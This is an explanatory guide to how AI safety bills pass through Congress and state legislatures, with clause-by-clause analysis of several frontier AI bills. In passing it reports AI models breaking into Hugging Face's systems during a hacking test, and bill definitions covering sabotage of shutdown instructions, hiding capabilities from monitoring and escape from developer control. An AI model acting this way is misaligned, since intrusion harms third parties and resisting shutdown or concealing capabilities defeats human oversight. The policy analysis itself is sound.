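# How AI safety bills move through US legislatures, where advocates can change them, and how they win support from both parties

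## The stages a bill passes through and who can stop it

An AI safety bill is a proposed law meant to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. It can begin in Congress or in any of the fifty state legislatures, and the process is much the same in each. A legislator introduces the bill, a committee examines and rewrites it, the legislature votes, and the president or governor signs or vetoes it. Most bills, whatever their subject, fail, usually without a vote.

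State laws give a fair idea of what these bills contain. California and New York each enacted one in 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that both laws require developers of frontier models (the most capable AI systems) to adopt a safety framework, assess their models for the most serious risks and report serious safety incidents to regulators. A safety framework is a written plan that states which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds one. In 2026, Illinois legislators added a yearly outside audit to these requirements in SB 315, which the law firm Steptoe (2026) lists as enacted. Connecticut adopted only one part of this approach, protection for employees of frontier developers who report wrongdoing. Other bills add liability, so that people harmed by an AI system can sue its maker.

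Each bill also has to define whom it covers. Drafters usually set a threshold of computing power, training cost or company revenue, and a developer below it has no duties under the bill. Changing that number changes who must comply, even if the rest of the text stays the same.

### From draft to signature

Suppose a senator wants frontier developers to report serious incidents to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing and standards center. Her staff write the bill, normally with lawyers from the Senate's drafting office and often with suggestions from outside groups. Nobody can stop her from introducing it, because any member of Congress may introduce almost any bill.

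In practice, the chamber's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, then refers the bill to a committee according to its subject. A House bill that touches several subjects can go to several committees, each of which then has a say over it. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides whether the bill gets a hearing, where witnesses testify, and a markup, where members debate, amend and vote on the text. The chair can also do nothing, and doesn't have to explain why.

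A bill that leaves committee needs time on the floor. In the House, the Speaker and the rest of the majority leadership control the schedule. In the Senate, the majority leader does, though 41 senators acting together can keep most bills from reaching a final vote. After one chamber passes the bill, the other starts over with its own committee, chair and calendar, unless its members have already been working on a companion version.

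Both chambers must pass the same text. If their versions differ, they send amendments back and forth or appoint a conference committee to write a compromise, which each chamber must accept or reject as a whole. The president then has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If he does neither, it becomes law, unless Congress's adjournment prevents him from returning it, in which case it dies.

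A Congress lasts two years, and any bill still unfinished at the end expires. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027, so sponsors of any federal AI bills still pending then will have to reintroduce them and start again at committee referral.

Many bills do not follow this sequence, and the process is "rarely predictable," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). Party leaders can bring a bill straight to the floor without a markup, or fold its text into a bill about something else.

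State bills go through the same stages as federal ones, but under different pressures. Every state legislature except Nebraska's has two chambers. Most finish their year's work by July, so a bill can die because the session ran out. In most state senates a bare majority can end debate, and one party often holds both chambers and the governorship, which is called a trifecta. Parties in that position can pass AI laws without their opponents' help, and many do. Only 31 percent of the state AI laws that Brennen counted in the first half of 2026 had sponsors from both parties. Some states also have their own hurdles. California's appropriations committees, for example, put costly bills on a suspense file and decide on them all at once. Governors often have more ways to change a bill than a president does.

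### Veto points and pivotal voters

A veto point is a stage at which one person or group can stop a bill. In Congress, those who can do this include the committee chairs, the Speaker, the Senate majority leader, any 41 senators and the president. The sponsor has to get past all of them, so an opponent needs to win over only one.

Few of these powers are absolute. In 2025, House members used a seldom-invoked rule to force a vote on releasing the Epstein files over the Speaker's resistance. *Congress's productive 2025* (2025), an article in The Fulcrum from the legislative tracking site GovTrack, treats this as highly significant on the ground that a Speaker has no more important task than deciding what reaches the floor. Veto points also don't favor one side of the AI debate, because they protect current law regardless of who supports it. When a group of Republican senators tried in 2025 to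 put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, the proposal failed in the Senate.

In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Keith Krehbiel offered a way to work out whose vote matters at the stages that end in a vote. A simple version ranks all hundred senators by how strict a law they want, strictest first, and assumes that each prefers whichever policy is closer to her own ideal. If a bill needs 60 votes, its sponsors collect them from the top of the ranking. The first 59 senators would vote yes anyway, so the sixtieth, called the pivotal voter, decides whether the bill passes.

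A bill's strictness could be scored from 0, the status quo of no federal rules on frontier developers, to 100, the strictest law anyone has proposed. If the sixtieth senator's ideal is 30, she votes for a bill at 50 because it is 20 points from her ideal, while the status quo is 30 points away. She votes against a bill at 70 because it is 40 points away. Her limit is 60, twice her ideal.

If the president's ideal is 20, by the same reasoning he signs nothing above 40. A sponsor who wants 80 must therefore come down to 40, unless two thirds of both chambers would override a veto. If the sixty-seventh senator's ideal is 25 and the House is similarly divided, a bill just under 50 can become law even if the president vetoes it. In either case, legislators whose ideals are 80 or 90 don't affect the outcome, however many of them there are.

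The model omits committee chairs, so it cannot explain why a bill that 60 senators would support never comes up for a vote. It also places everyone on a single line, which fits AI poorly because a senator may favor incident reports and still want to stop states from requiring them. But it helps readers focus on the right people and understand the seat counts.

### The arithmetic of the Congress that convenes in January 2027

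A bill needs a majority of those voting to pass the House, or 218 if all 435 members vote. Under suspension of the rules, a fast House procedure that bars floor amendments, it needs two thirds of those voting, or 290 at full attendance. In the Senate, cloture, the vote that ends debate, takes 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, which at full attendance is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate. Absences lower all of these numbers except the one for cloture, which is three fifths of all sitting senators, present or not.

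Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, according to Associated Press race calls reported in NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). They will hold the Senate 56 to 44, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Democrats to take control of the Senate in January* (2026). Mesa's *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* (2026) likewise puts them four votes short of 60 after flipping nine seats. In the House, Skinner's *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (2026) counted at least 259 Democrats on December 2, so Republicans can hold at most 176. Three seats were still undecided: one in Minnesota, where the Democrat led by 324 votes going into a recount, and two in Louisiana, with runoffs on December 12.

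| Vote | Needed if all members vote | Republicans the Democrats need | Democrats the Republicans need |
|---|---|---|---|
| House majority | 218 | none | at least 42 |
| House suspension of the rules, or veto override | 290 | 28 to 31 | at least 114 |
| Senate majority | 51 | none | 7 (6 if the vice president breaks a tie) |
| Senate cloture | 60 | 4 | 16 |
| Senate veto override | 67 | 11 | 23 |

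House Democrats can pass an AI safety bill without Republican votes, but Senate Democrats need four Republicans to join them. The bill then goes to Donald Trump, who can veto it until his term ends in January 2029. Overriding a veto would take eleven Republican senators, a quarter of the party's senators, and about thirty House Republicans, all voting against a president of their own party. An override is hard to count on, so it makes more sense for a sponsor to ask early what the White House would accept.

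Republicans cannot pass a bill without Democratic votes, but they can block one even if three of their senators defect, because blocking takes 41 senators and they have 44.

Reconciliation, a budget procedure, would let Democrats pass a bill with a simple majority instead of 60 votes, but it is strictly limited to matters such as spending and taxes, so it would not cover a duty to report AI incidents. A majority could also abolish the 60-vote rule outright. Mesa thinks the Senate is unlikely to decide that question before the 2028 election, since Trump could veto whatever passed. Senators Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Republican, have proposed a smaller change that would keep the threshold in general but let bipartisan bills through on a simple majority. This would make a bipartisan AI bill much easier to pass, but the proposal itself needs 67 votes, and Daines leaves the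 Senate in January.

### Why most bills die

A bill can be likely to pass each stage and still be unlikely to become law. It might face six stages: committee and floor votes in the first chamber, committee and floor votes in the second, agreement on a common text, and signature. If it had a 60 percent chance at each, which is generous, its chance of passing all six would be 0.6 to the sixth power, or about 4.7 percent (one in 21).

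That calculation treats the stages as independent, but the people at each stage consider what the others are likely to do. A chair has little reason to hold a markup on a bill that the majority leader will never schedule for a vote, and a leader has little reason to give floor time to a bill the president has promised to veto. Support from the leadership therefore improves a bill's chances at every stage.

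Suppose half of all bills have such backing and a 95 percent chance of passing each stage, while the other half have a 25 percent chance. The average chance at each stage, across all bills, is still 60 percent. But now 74 percent of the backed bills become law, along with about one in 4,000 of the rest. That is about 37 of every hundred bills, compared with fewer than five if every bill had a 60 percent chance at each stage. In that simpler case, raising the chance at one stage from 60 to 90 percent raises a bill's overall chance from about 5 percent to 7. When backing matters this much, improving a single stage does very little for a bill without it, while gaining that backing raises the bill's overall chance from about one in 4,000 to 74 percent.

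Members of the 118th Congress (2023–2024) introduced 19,316 bills and resolutions, according to Rogers (2025). The news site TribLive, using GovTrack's database, reports that 274 were enacted, the fewest of any Congress in that database. That is 1.4 percent of the measures introduced, and the share would be slightly higher without resolutions that could never have become law. Rogers's success rate of 3.3 percent is higher because it counts 636 measures that "passed", a looser test than enactment.

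Most proposals clearly stop in committee. Between January and August 2026, members of Congress introduced 6,128 measures and committees reported 518, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026), though some of the 518 were introduced in 2025. The second chamber is nearly as hard to get through. In the same eight months, the House passed 291 of its own bills, and the Senate passed 20 House bills. Thirty-four measures became public law. Trump vetoed none, as one would expect when his own party controlled both chambers and could block bills he opposed before they reached him.

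These rates make Congress look more idle than it is, because leaders pack many bills into one. GovTrack's tally for 2025, in The Fulcrum, shows 61 laws signed but 196 bills enacted when those folded into larger packages are included. The annual defense bill alone included 40. At the same ratio of about three to one, between 4 and 5 percent of bills in the 118th Congress would have been enacted. The practice has grown over decades. Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows* (2024) reports that Congress passed about 828 bills per two-year term in the 1950s and an average of 355 per term over the five full terms before the 118th, while bills grew longer.

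AI bills are more likely to pass in the states than in Congress. The tracking firm MultiState, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, counted fewer than 200 state AI bills in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, counts more than 1,500 across 45 states in 2026. Using MultiState's figures, the Institute for Family Studies (2026) reports that states enacted 136 of 1,136 AI bills in 2025. That 12 percent rate is more than eight times the rate for federal measures of all kinds in the 118th Congress. Brennen counts 159 state AI laws in 2025 and another 109 by July 1, 2026. The 2025 totals differ, presumably because trackers define AI laws differently.

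Very few of these laws are AI safety laws in the sense used here. Only 26 of the 136 laws regulated AI companies directly, about 2 percent of the bills introduced. Fourteen of the laws that states passed in the first half of 2026 deal with companion chatbots, and others deal with health insurers' use of AI or with dynamic pricing. A handful of states took up frontier bills modeled on California's and New York's in 2026, and Brennen found that only Illinois was about to enact one. As the Senate entered its last week before the midterms, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure in Congress with a plausible chance before the elections was a weak one on consumers' electricity costs.

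## Getting a bill onto the agenda, drafted and introduced

A sponsor can change any word of a bill on her own authority until she introduces it. After that, a change takes a committee vote, a floor amendment or a new bill, and other people have already committed themselves to the old wording. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer of 2026 with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. She revised it in November, and Obernolte has not signed on to the new version, though *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the two are still talking.

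A draft that nobody has introduced can change within days. In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was showing lawmakers its own confidential draft bill. Politico published it on October 16, and safety advocates objected. By October 20 the company had said it would rewrite part of the text, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

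Most bills fail however well they are worded, so a clause that advocates get into a bill early may never become law. But clauses often reappear in later bills, and legislators copy from existing laws. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says Politico found that Anthropic's draft bill mirrored language in California's AI laws.

### From a problem to a bill number

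A House member can employ up to 18 permanent staff, many of them in the district, and the aide who handles AI usually handles several unrelated subjects too. The aide hears about a problem from the news, a hearing, a constituent or a lobbyist. If the member is interested, the aide asks others for solutions, and outside groups send memos, model clauses and occasionally whole bills. For example, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a complete model law on advanced AI in April 2024. Zvi's *RTFB* reproduces the announcement.

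The office then sends instructions to its chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers keep drafts confidential and take no position on the policy. To turn an idea like "companies should report serious incidents" into enforceable text, the lawyers need to know which companies must report, which incidents count, how many days companies have, and what happens if they don't report. An outside group with good answers to those questions has a fair chance of seeing them in the bill.

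Next the sponsor recruits cosponsors, who can ask for changes in exchange for signing on, and outside groups willing to endorse the bill publicly. Endorsers often see a bill before the public does. For example, the press release announcing the AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, included supportive statements from the leaders of five advocacy groups, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

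Some sponsors also publish a discussion draft, which FedScoop defines as a bill not yet formally introduced. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan released one, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026, and gave an email address for comments. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which advocates AI safety rules, had launched advertisements in Massachusetts that same week urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful on balance because it would displace so much state law. The pair then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contained only one part of the draft, according to the Washington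 Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Nobody outside the two offices can say how much the comments influenced that decision.

Introducing a bill is easy. A House member drops the signed text into a box called the hopper or submits it electronically, and the bill gets a number.

### Policy windows and the warnings of September 2026

Good proposals can go years without interest from anyone in power. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transportation policy to try to explain why proposals get taken up when they do. He described three processes that run mostly independently: problems gain and lose attention, often because of a disaster; specialists develop proposals, whether or not anyone is asking for them; and politics changes with elections,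 public mood and turnover in office. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to join all three, and it usually closes soon. There is rarely time to write a good bill during a crisis, so the window benefits advocates who already have one.

OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the models' hacking abilities. Lieu and Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) two days later. They could move that quickly because the text was already drafted. The copy on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of July 13.

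In the second week of September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their companies' products posed existential risks. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the warnings had "breathed new life" into existing bipartisan bills. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their AI testing bill, which was almost a year old. Lieu promoted his own bill, and two other House members announced a caucus to work on a federal framework.

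Members of Congress had many AI safety proposals, perhaps too many. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no bill had a critical mass of support. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test models, and Lieu and Moran wanted Homeland Security to be able to shut them down. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a kill switch that companies would control, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Senate negotiators had an unreleased draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

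President Trump called the danger from AI a "hoax." Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves, and the House was about to leave for six weeks, until after the election. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no proposal that would get a vote. Even a bill that every sponsor supported would have needed Johnson to give it floor time and Trump to sign it. No AI safety law passed before the election, and the lack of consensus probably mattered less than Johnson's and Trump's positions.

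That outcome agrees with Kingdon, who thought no other single person could match a president's influence over the agenda. But it is weak confirmation, because "politics" is such a broad category that one can nearly always find something in it to explain a bill's failure afterward. It helps that Everett and Gold made this judgment in advance, describing the window as "essentially shut" on September 16, seven weeks before the election.

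Judging Kingdon's account only by whether bills passed would also be unfair, because he set out to explain which subjects and proposals officials take seriously, and those did change. By early December, Congress had three substantial frontier AI proposals, and Hashim and colleagues report that all three would let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. It is hard to tell how much of this the September warnings caused, since the Hugging Face breach came before them and a Democratic election victory came after. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsors one of the three, cited both "recent AI incidents" and warnings from experts.

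### Reading S. 2938 clause by clause

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is a good example to study because it has only five sections. Hawley introduced it on September 29, 2025. It would create a program in the Energy Department to test the most powerful AI systems and advise Congress on permanent rules.

It applies to any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Secretary may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, which is as hard as passing a law. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models. Without the joint resolution requirement, the Secretary could lower the threshold alone, but a Secretary who disliked the program could also raise it until the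 program covered nobody.

The program would measure how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident." The definition includes a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets." Taken literally, the "and" means that this kind of incident must erode all three, whereas with "or," mass unemployment alone would be enough.

Another kind is a "loss-of-control scenario," which has seven versions. One is an AI system behaving contrary to its instructions. A chatbot that writes 120 words when its user asked for 100 has arguably done that. Only the last version, unpredictable behavior, has to be "harmful to humanity." Moving those three words to the top of the list, so that they applied to all seven versions, would exclude the chatbot. As the bill stands, the broad definition places little burden on companies, because it guides testing and nobody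 has to report incidents. If a later amendment added a reporting duty and reused the definition without narrowing it, companies would have to report millions of trivial glitches.

A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The phrase "substantially modifies" covers a company that heavily retrains someone else's open model, which might otherwise escape the definition. The definition applies regardless of revenue, which closes a gap that other drafts leave open. One such draft reserves its main duties for companies above a revenue threshold. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an essay on that draft, points out that a very large developer with nothing yet to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence, would avoid most of those duties.

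Developers must take part in the program and, on request, hand over whatever it needs, which may include code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model and would let anyone run it). Nobody may deploy a covered system without complying. A developer complies by participating and handing over materials, so a system that does terribly in testing can still go on sale. The program is therefore not a licensing scheme, though it resembles one. If the ban instead covered any system "not approved by the Secretary," the Energy Department could keep products off the market. "Deploy" means giving access to someone outside the company, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months without deploying it, unless the drafters added "or uses internally."

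Choosing the Energy Department makes some sense, since the bill calls for classified testing and the department runs national laboratories experienced in classified work. The choice of agency can also affect which committee gets a bill, but naming the Energy Secretary was not enough to get this one referred to the Energy Committee. The Senate refers bills by their predominant subject, and this one went to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, was working on a rival bill. Drafting the program as an amendment to a statute that the Energy Committee oversees would have strengthened the case for sending it there, but would not have guaranteed it.

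The fine is "not less than" $1 million for each day of violation, or at least $365 million a year. Changing "less" to "more" would turn the minimum into a maximum, letting a judge fine a company as little as one dollar. The clause also doesn't specify who brings the case or how a company can contest it, and opponents would surely raise those omissions.

The bill provides no money for the program, which the department would have 90 days to set up, presumably with existing staff and equipment. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes the missing funds and also objects that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is effectively regulation and would certainly grow into more. This objection has some merit, since the program must draw up options for dealing with superintelligence that include "potential nationalization." But those options are recommendations, and acting on them would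 generally take another law.

Finally, the program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. Because the sunset clause covers "the program" rather than "this Act," the duty to participate and the ban on deployment would remain law after the program ended. A court could resolve the problem, but a drafter could quickly fix it by changing the wording to "this Act."

### A kill switch instead of a test

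Lieu and Moran's Kill Switch Act is meant for use after something has gone wrong, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal want the government to learn what AI systems can do before deciding how to regulate them. The details below come from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

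| | Hawley-Blumenthal (S. 2938) | Lieu-Moran (H.R. 9917) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations in training | Over $100 million in training compute and at least $500 million earned from the system in the prior year |
| Main duty | Take part in testing, hand over materials | Keep the ability to shut the system down, report incidents within 15 days |
| Agency | Energy Department | Homeland Security Department |
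| Power to stop a model | None based on test results | Emergency orders to slow or shut it down |
| Daily fine | At least $1 million | Up to $2 million, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |
| Updating the definitions | Joint resolution of Congress | The department, every year |

H.R. 9917 needs narrower definitions because reports and shutdown orders depend on them. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and hiding a capability from monitoring. The bill also uses the term "loss-of-control scenario", but according to Rozen (2026) in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, here it means a risky action that the developer did not intend. A chatbot that merely disobeys an instruction would probably not be covered.

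The bill amends the Homeland Security Act and went to the House Homeland Security Committee, so in this case the agency, statute and committee all match. It was still in committee in late November, when Lieu hoped to pass it during the lame duck session.

The bill's text fits the Hugging Face breach poorly. Broadband Breakfast points out that an incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing," and a system counts only if its operator offers it to others. The breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The testing exception is reasonable, since without it companies might have to report every experiment that succeeds in making a model misbehave. The incident also arguably left the test when the models reached another company's servers. But the bill still wouldn't cover the unreleased model, and it might not cover a new product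 with no sales in the prior year. Having a draft ready let the sponsors act while they had the opportunity, but it also meant the text was written before anyone knew what the emergency would look like. An amendment covering models in internal use would close most of the gap.

### The SAFE AI Act, still open for comment

On November 19, 2026, Beyer, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of a bill they had not yet finished. According to Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. States could go further. Jacobs called this a floor for protecting the public, while Maloy said it "leaves room for Utah." The clause is valuable because both parties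 can defend it in their own terms, and neither had to give anything up for it.

Beyer said they were still seeking input on the text from experts and safety leaders "in coordination with committees of jurisdiction." Coordinating with the committees matters because a chair whose staff helped with the wording has less reason to ignore the bill. The discussion draft followed on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

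Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal and external use. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties. CAISI, Commerce's AI testing center, could also require developers to limit how fast their models gain capabilities.

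Anyone can still ask the sponsors to change the draft, and small changes to its wording could matter a lot. Most of the duties would begin only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. A company might ask for 24 months and a safety group for six, and the sponsors would only have to change one number. The draft says CAISI "may" limit capability growth, so an administration opposed to such limits could choose not to impose them. Changing "may" to "shall" would make that harder, but it would probably also make it harder to find Republican cosponsors besides Maloy, the only one so far.

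With so little of this Congress left, the sponsors lose almost nothing by waiting until January and using the comments to improve the text.

### Who should hold the pen

Congressional offices need outside help with AI safety bills because few aides know how developers measure training compute, or what an evaluator can learn without a model's weights. Experts also catch mistakes that look harmless. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed a legislative blueprint from OpenAI that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), it found that CAISI could not block a model and that developers could release one anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. A busy generalist could easily have read the deadline clause as a sensible protection against delay, but an understaffed agency would miss a lot of deadlines.

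The same example also counts against outside drafting, since a developer supplied the clause. Anthropic's draft raised similar suspicions. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The harm also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic replied that these were "sensible policies" it had openly advocated since June. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already is.

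Letting rivals see the text in time to attack it helps with this problem. Leaving the drafting to safety groups would not solve it, because they have interests and blind spots of their own, and neither would refusing outside text, because much lobbying consists of this sort of help to legislators who already agree. When ARI (2026) and a long list of other groups wrote to Senate leaders on September 16, the negotiators' draft was still secret, so they could only ask for general principles: binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Critics of Anthropic's draft could read its clauses because of a leak, and they got a promise of revisions within four days. A sponsor can get the same scrutiny without a leak by publishing a discussion draft, or by having experts report in public before anyone writes the bill, as California did before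 its 2025 law.

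## Committee referral, hearings and markup

After a bill is introduced, control passes from its sponsor to the chair of the committee that receives it. The chair normally keeps control until the committee "reports" the bill, which means voting to send it to the full chamber.

### Where a bill goes

The House parliamentarian assigns each bill to a primary committee, and to others if parts of it fall within their jurisdiction. When Obernolte introduced a bill in February 2026 to create a commission on robotics, it went to the Science Committee and also to Energy and Commerce, Foreign Affairs, and Education and Workforce, according to Congress.wiki's *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026). Each committee considers only the provisions in its own jurisdiction. The additional committees often agree to skip their review in exchange for a letter acknowledging their jurisdiction, but a chair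 who dislikes the bill can refuse to skip it. The Senate normally sends a bill to one committee.

Many committees have jurisdiction over some part of AI policy, so a drafter can partly choose which ones receive a bill. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which the House Science Committee oversees, so a bill that lets CAISI run voluntary tests goes to that committee. If the sponsor makes the tests compulsory and has the Federal Trade Commission enforce them, the bill will probably go to Energy and Commerce as well, or instead. The *AI Primer for Congress* (2026), a committee guide from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, describes Energy and Commerce as having the broadest jurisdiction of any authorizing committee (one that creates programs and rules but doesn't fund them). Export controls on AI chips fall under the Banking Committee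 in the Senate and Foreign Affairs in the House, so a bill that combines them with safety tests has to satisfy a different set of chairs in each chamber.

Referrals rarely change after a bill is introduced, so an outsider who wants to influence which committee gets it has to act before then, by asking the sponsor's staff to check the draft with the parliamentarian.

Party leaders prefer some committees over others. After Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft in June 2026, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said he would look to Energy and Commerce and its chairman, Brett Guthrie, for AI legislation, according to the Miami Herald. A frontier AI bill from the Science Committee would therefore have started at a disadvantage.

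### The chair's power to do nothing

In 2025, twelve Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee urged its chairman, Ted Cruz, to hold a markup of the committee's part of that year's budget bill, which included the proposed moratorium on state AI laws (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Commerce Committee Democrats Call for Regular Order*). They could only ask, because the chairman sets the agenda.

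A change of chair can affect a bill's chances more than a change to its text. In 2024 Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, chaired the same committee and was lead sponsor of the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, into law. Her committee approved the bill (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*), but it never reached a final vote. Cantwell later said that it and other bills "kind of got stuck in the lame duck" (IAPP, *A view from DC*). Cruz was chair by the time Cantwell and three colleagues from both parties reintroduced it in early 2026 (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership*, 2026).

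Political scientists disagree about how much power committee chairs have to keep a bill from a vote, a power they call gatekeeping. Christophe Crombez, Tim Groseclose and Keith Krehbiel argued in *Gatekeeping* (2006) that true gatekeeping is rare, because most legislatures let a majority take a bill away from a committee. On this view, a chair can block a bill only if most members, or most members of the majority party, are willing to leave it in committee.

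In 1988 Colorado voters approved an amendment called GAVEL (Give a Vote to Every Legislator), which required committees to consider every bill on its merits and vote on it. Gary Cox, Thad Kousser and Mathew McCubbins compared the legislature before and after the change in *Party Power or Preferences?* (2010) and found that the majority party lost some of its control over what passed. This suggests that committees had been blocking some bills that could have passed, not just bills that would have failed anyway. Colorado is only one state, though, and the study is better evidence about parties than about individual chairs.

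*Congressional committees, legislative influence, and the hegemony of chairs* (2018), by Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler, follows the same members of Congress as their committee positions change, so differences in talent or ambition between legislators can't explain the results. It finds that members gain a lot of influence over legislation when they become chairs, but little when they join a committee as ordinary members. An advocacy group may therefore gain more by persuading a committee's chair than by recruiting eight of its junior members.

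An outsider can ask a chair for a hearing or a markup, but the request is stronger if it comes through members of the chair's party, or from employers and local officials in the chair's district. It also helps to ask for something small. A chair who won't hold a markup on a licensing bill might agree to a hearing on AI-assisted cyberattacks.

### Witnesses and the hearing record

The public can watch congressional hearings, but witnesses need an invitation. The majority's staff choose most of them, and the minority usually gets one. The minority can also demand a day of hearings with its own witnesses, but seldom does. Generally only the chair or a committee majority can issue a subpoena. In August 2026, House Democrats who wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath sent OpenAI 23 questions, due August 24, but only Speaker Johnson could bring about the hearing, according to *Congress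 sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026). The same Democrats will control the committees in January and can then call the hearing themselves.

The table covers the whole committee stage in Congress. Individual committees set some of the deadlines, so the clerk is the person to ask.

| Step | What an outsider can submit | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | Advice on wording that affects jurisdiction | Sponsor's staff | Before introduction |
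| Scheduling | A request for a hearing or markup | Chair's staff, and allies in the chair's party | Weeks or months ahead |
| Witness list | Names, with a summary of what each person would add | Majority and minority committee staff | Before the public notice, normally a week ahead of the hearing |
| Written testimony | A full statement, if invited; the House also wants disclosure of federal and foreign funding | Committee clerk | Usually one or two days before |
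| Hearing record | A letter or study | Any committee member willing to enter it | At the hearing, or while the record stays open, often for two weeks |
| Questions for the record | Draft questions for the witnesses | Committee members' staff | While the record stays open |
| Amendment | Exact wording and a short explanation | A committee member | Several days before the markup |
| Committee report | Sentences explaining what a clause means | Committee staff, or a member writing separate views | Immediately after the vote; House members get at least two days for their views |

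Getting a letter into most hearing records requires a member's help, which takes the member a few seconds. Representative Darrell Issa, who chaired a House Judiciary hearing on AI in September 2025, entered letters from the startup group Engine and the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, according to House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *AI at a Crossroads*. Few members read such letters, but they are more useful when a chair needs them for something. Shortly before the 2024 vote on the AI Safety Institute, a group of organizations wrote in support of it. The Senate Commerce Committee publicized their letter before the markup, in *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*.

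Questions for the record, which members can send to witnesses in writing after a hearing, deserve more attention than they get. The answers go into the published record. At a hearing, a chief executive can evade a question until the member's five minutes run out. That is harder to do in a written answer to a specific question, such as how many models the company used internally last year before finishing its safety tests. The company may still refuse to answer, but its refusal will be in writing too. Staff who handle several subjects are often glad when advocates send them two or three good questions.

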